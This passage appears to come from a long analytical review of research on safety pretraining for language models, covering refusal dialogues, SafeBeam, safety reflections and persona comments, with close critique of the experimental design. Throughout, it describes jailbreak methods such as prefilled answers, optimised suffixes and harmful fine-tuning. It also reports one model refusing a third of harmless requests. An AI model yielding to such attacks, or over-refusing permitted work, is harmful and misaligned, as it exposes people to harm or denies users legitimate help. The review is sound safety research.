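The drop from 33.6% to 25.1% does not isolate the effect of the dialogue form, because adding the dialogues also introduced material from documents that scored 4 or 5, which the earlier model had not seen in any version. Some of the improvement may come from learning that fraud and threats exist and that people disapprove of them. Articles about the same documents might have taught this without a user, an assistant or a refusal. A fair test of the dialogue form would train one model on the dialogues and another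 on the same number of tokens of explanatory text based on the same pages.

The step also doesn't show whether grounding the dialogues in web pages helps, since every dialogue in RefuseWeb came from a web page. Requests that a language model invented from a list of harms, paired with the same kind of refusals, might have worked as well or better.

The order of addition matters too, because two kinds of data can overlap in what they teach. Let $f$ be the ASR for a given set of additions to the safest documents, with $P$ for the rephrased text and $R$ for the refusals. The published step is

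$$f(P) - f(P,R) = 33.6 - 25.1 = 8.5$$

If the refusals had come first, their step would have been $43.8 - f(R)$, where $f(R)$ is the score of a model with the refusals but no rephrased text. The paper doesn't report $f(R)$, so the published figures are compatible with very different splits between refusals and rephrasing. To use two invented scores, if $f(R)$ were 30%, the refusals would account for 13.8 points and rephrasing for 4.9. If it were 40%, the refusals would account for 3.8 points and rephrasing for 14.9.

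Training the missing model would take one more run and would settle this. Training a few of the models twice would also help. The paper gives a single rate for each mix, so readers can't tell how much the rate would change if the same data were reordered.

### The harmfulness marker and the 8% figure

The paper's best-known result is a drop from 38.8% to about 8%. Maini and colleagues give the lower figure as 8.4% in the April abstract and 8.3% in the introduction. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they give the drop as 38.8% to 8.4%. The intermediate rates in the table come from the April version.

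The fall from 20.0% to 8.4% comes from the harmfulness marker and SafeBeam, not from the refusal dialogues. At each step, SafeBeam drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Using the marker also seems to bring unsafe originals back into the corpus, so the pretraining data changes along with the decoding.

The marker was far less effective when the researchers used it only in post-training, with an ASR of about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning. This is the paper's best evidence that timing matters, but it concerns the marker, and no model in the paper was trained on the refusal dialogues only at the end of pretraining.

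### General ability

Maini and colleagues ran nine standard tests on models from the same series. They report scores for refusals and moral education together, not for the dialogues alone.

| Pretraining data | Average of nine tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Only documents that score 0 | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus rephrased documents | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
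| Plus refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The average score hardly changes, which is the basis for the paper's claim that safety pretraining doesn't reduce performance. But some of the tests could not have detected a loss. MMLU, a broad exam, offers four answers to each question, so guessing gives 25%. CommonsenseQA offers five, and all four models scored within about a point of the 20% expected from guessing.

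The mathematics score fell from 7.7% to 4.7% when the refusals and moral education went in. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so this is a drop from about 102 correct answers to 62. Treating the two results as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.077 \times 0.923 + 0.047 \times 0.953}{1{,}319}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The drop of 3 points is larger than that, so chance variation in the questions is unlikely to explain it, though chance variation in training still could. Sam and colleagues later got 7.4% on GSM8K with nominally the same recipe and 4.9% with only the safest documents, which reverses the order. When results differ this much between runs, they give little reason to think that refusal dialogues harm arithmetic. This is still worth testing on a larger model, because a model that solves only 5% of school mathematics problems has little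 ability to lose.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues varied when the safety data entered the corpus. They added it from the first token, after 20% or 60% of the training tokens, or not at all. Until they added it, each model trained only on the safest documents. They ran the experiment with and without the harmfulness marker, and in both versions they introduced the refusal dialogues at the same time as the rephrased text.

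With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the model that never got the data was the least safe. The pattern was similar after post-training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 20% gave the lowest ASR. With SafeBeam, starting at the first token was best at all three stages, probably because SafeBeam relies on the connection between the marker and unsafe text, and an early start gives the model the whole run to learn it.

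The results were different for automatically optimised jailbreaks. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the model that started at the first token. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

The models also differed in how much safety data they saw:

| Start of the safety data | Tokens left to train on | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
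|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 600 billion | 37.2% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

If the share of refusal dialogues stayed constant once they were introduced, the model that started seeing them 60% of the way through training saw only 40% as many as the model that saw them from the first token. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but answer that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. This shows that more isn't always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, which would produce the same peak even if timing made no difference.

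The design also can't show what happens when safety data comes early and then stops, because every model that got the data kept getting it until the end of training. A cleaner experiment would place a fixed set of dialogues in the first, middle or last third of the run.

The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts first, so that safety data attaches to something stable. Early safety data might otherwise teach shallow rules. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the higher test scores of the model that started at once count slightly against the idea that early safety data interferes with basic learning. (The scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. TriviaQA results are so much lower here that the two papers must have run the test differently.)

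### Harder attacks on SafeLM

The four test sets in the ablation consist of plain harmful requests. In June 2026, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested SafeLM against stronger attacks and compared it with two of their own 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with ordinary pretraining and one with a new method called Safety Reflection Pretraining.

All three refused nearly every plain request. But SafeLM often complied when the attacker supplied the first few characters of the answer or added an automatically optimised suffix to the request. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both SafeLM and the ordinary model complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's compliance rate, but it stayed above 60%.

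Part of the gap between these figures and the much lower 8.4% comes from how the two teams counted. Li and colleagues' judge prompt counts any sign of willingness to comply, as well as the vague or very short answers that the original SafeLM tests ignored. The fine-tuning also differed, since the rate above 75% follows training on harmful answers, while the 8.4% follows training on school mathematics.

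Differences in training also complicate the comparison between the models. Li and colleagues post-trained their own models on a different dataset, to which they added examples of an assistant recovering after a bad start. These examples give a model direct practice against the attack that supplies the first words of its response. The description of SafeLM's post-training doesn't mention such examples, but SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining.

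Even so, the weakness is consistent with the training data. In a refusal dialogue, the assistant declines at the start of its turn or after a sentence of reasons, so the dialogues include no answers that have already begun to comply. A developer could write some dialogues in which the assistant starts to agree, notices the harm and stops. The text before the stop would have to be free of hazardous detail, because the model trains on it as something an assistant writes.

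### What the toy medical world tests

Li and colleagues interpret SafeLM's weakness as a general limit of filtering and rewriting. They support this with MedSafetyWorld, the toy world of made-up drugs from the opening section, where models learn in post-training to refuse questions about which drug causes a harmful outcome.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless questions that ask which drug produces a safe outcome. Answering these requires the same step from outcome to drug as answering the harmful questions. Afterwards, the model trained with the harmful statements deleted answered 43% of the harmful questions. The model in the "Rewrite" condition, where a template called the outcome dangerous, answered 62%.

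"Rewrite" attaches a fixed warning to an intact fact, so it is a poor stand-in for SafeLM's rephrasing. It also has no equivalent of a refusal dialogue, in which an assistant declines a user's request.

Refusal dialogues would be quite easy to test in the toy world, and the test would take very little compute because the models are tiny and train on only about 2.5 billion tokens. A further condition would turn each harmful statement into a dialogue in which a user asks for a drug that causes heart failure and an assistant declines. The side effects would stay in the corpus, so the model could still work out the answer. The test would show whether practising refusals during pretraining stops the model from giving that answer under attack.

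### Safety reflections between sentences

Safety Reflection Pretraining keeps the documents in the training data and inserts safety labels into them. A program splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and the program inserts the label after the segment, with a category if it is unsafe. The document ends after the first unsafe label. The developer adds the same kind of labels to the post-training conversations, so the finished model checks its own answer every few sentences and stops if it finds something unsafe.

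This gives the model repeated chances to refuse, so a bad opening matters less. Li and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of post-training by putting the verdicts in one, both or neither. These are the shares of harmful requests with which the models complied:

| Verdicts in the training data | First characters supplied | Optimised suffix, DirectHarm4 requests | Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests |
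|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Pretraining on the verdicts did not help by itself, and it made the model more vulnerable on one test. It helped only when post-training used the same format. Refusal dialogues have an advantage here because ordinary post-training already includes examples of an assistant declining requests.

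The method held up well against fine-tuning only when the company running the model took two extra measures. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model through the company's service, so the company can mix about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With both measures, the model complied with no harmful requests after benign fine-tuning and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without them, as with a model anyone can download, the rates were 21% and 80%, and the 80% rate is no better than SafeLM's.

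### First-person reflections

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, also keeps the harmful documents. Minder and colleagues used a program to insert each moral reflection, a short comment on the preceding text, at a random point in a document. They added these reflections to every document that scored 3 or more, and to an equal amount of harmless text so that the speaker wouldn't appear only beside harmful material.

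The model trained on both the document and the comment. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same reflective voice. A tenth of these were safety examples, and refusals appeared only at this stage.

The design avoids the main problem with the timing study. One model trained with the comments from the start. Another trained on the plain documents first, then on the same documents with the comments added in midtraining. In this second pass, the loss on the document text was masked, so the model trained only on the comments. Both models therefore trained on the same tokens and differed mainly in when the comments were added. A third model trained with the comments at both stages.

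In the moral dilemmas, the advantage of the early comments grew with scale. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the rate of misaligned choices was about 19 points lower than with comments only in midtraining. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only 4 points, so an experiment on small models could easily have missed the benefit.

All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them, and adding comments only in midtraining was enough at both scales. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent practice strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. If this carries over to refusal dialogues, a developer could add them only in midtraining, which would require far fewer dialogues and make mistakes easier to correct. General ability dropped slightly in the larger models that had comments in midtraining, but the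 researchers say this may have been chance.

These results may not carry over to refusal dialogues, because a comment on a document doesn't decline a request. One small-scale variant came closer to refusal by including reasons for refusing in the comments. The model trained on it made better choices in the dilemmas than the standard version, but resisted jailbreaks less well. Training on comments about harmful documents alone also produced less resistance to jailbreaks than training on comments about a mixture of harmful and harmless documents, which is another reason to include harmless counterparts in a set of refusals.

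### Whether refusals survive further training

RefuseWeb is meant to teach refusals in pretraining that survive benign fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested a similar idea by fine-tuning their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The ASR on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Training with comments from the first token gave no clear protection, although those models kept their lead in the moral dilemmas.

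This seems to conflict with the ablation, in which safety pretraining roughly halved the ASR after mathematics fine-tuning even without the marker. The two results could both be right. RefuseWeb contains examples of refusing, whereas the comments express values, and a model may retain the behaviour it was trained on most directly. That would favour the dialogue form, but testing it would require both kinds of data in the same experiment.

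A developer who controls the later training has an easy alternative, which is to mix safety examples into the new data. When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, the ASR returned to about 2% for every model. Refusals in pretraining would therefore be most valuable in models that other people download and fine-tune without such precautions.

Minder and colleagues also compared their smaller models with SafeLM. SafeLM had a lower ASR, but it refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17% and its ASR rose. At least part of SafeLM's resistance to jailbreaks therefore depended on the conversations it was trained on after pretraining.
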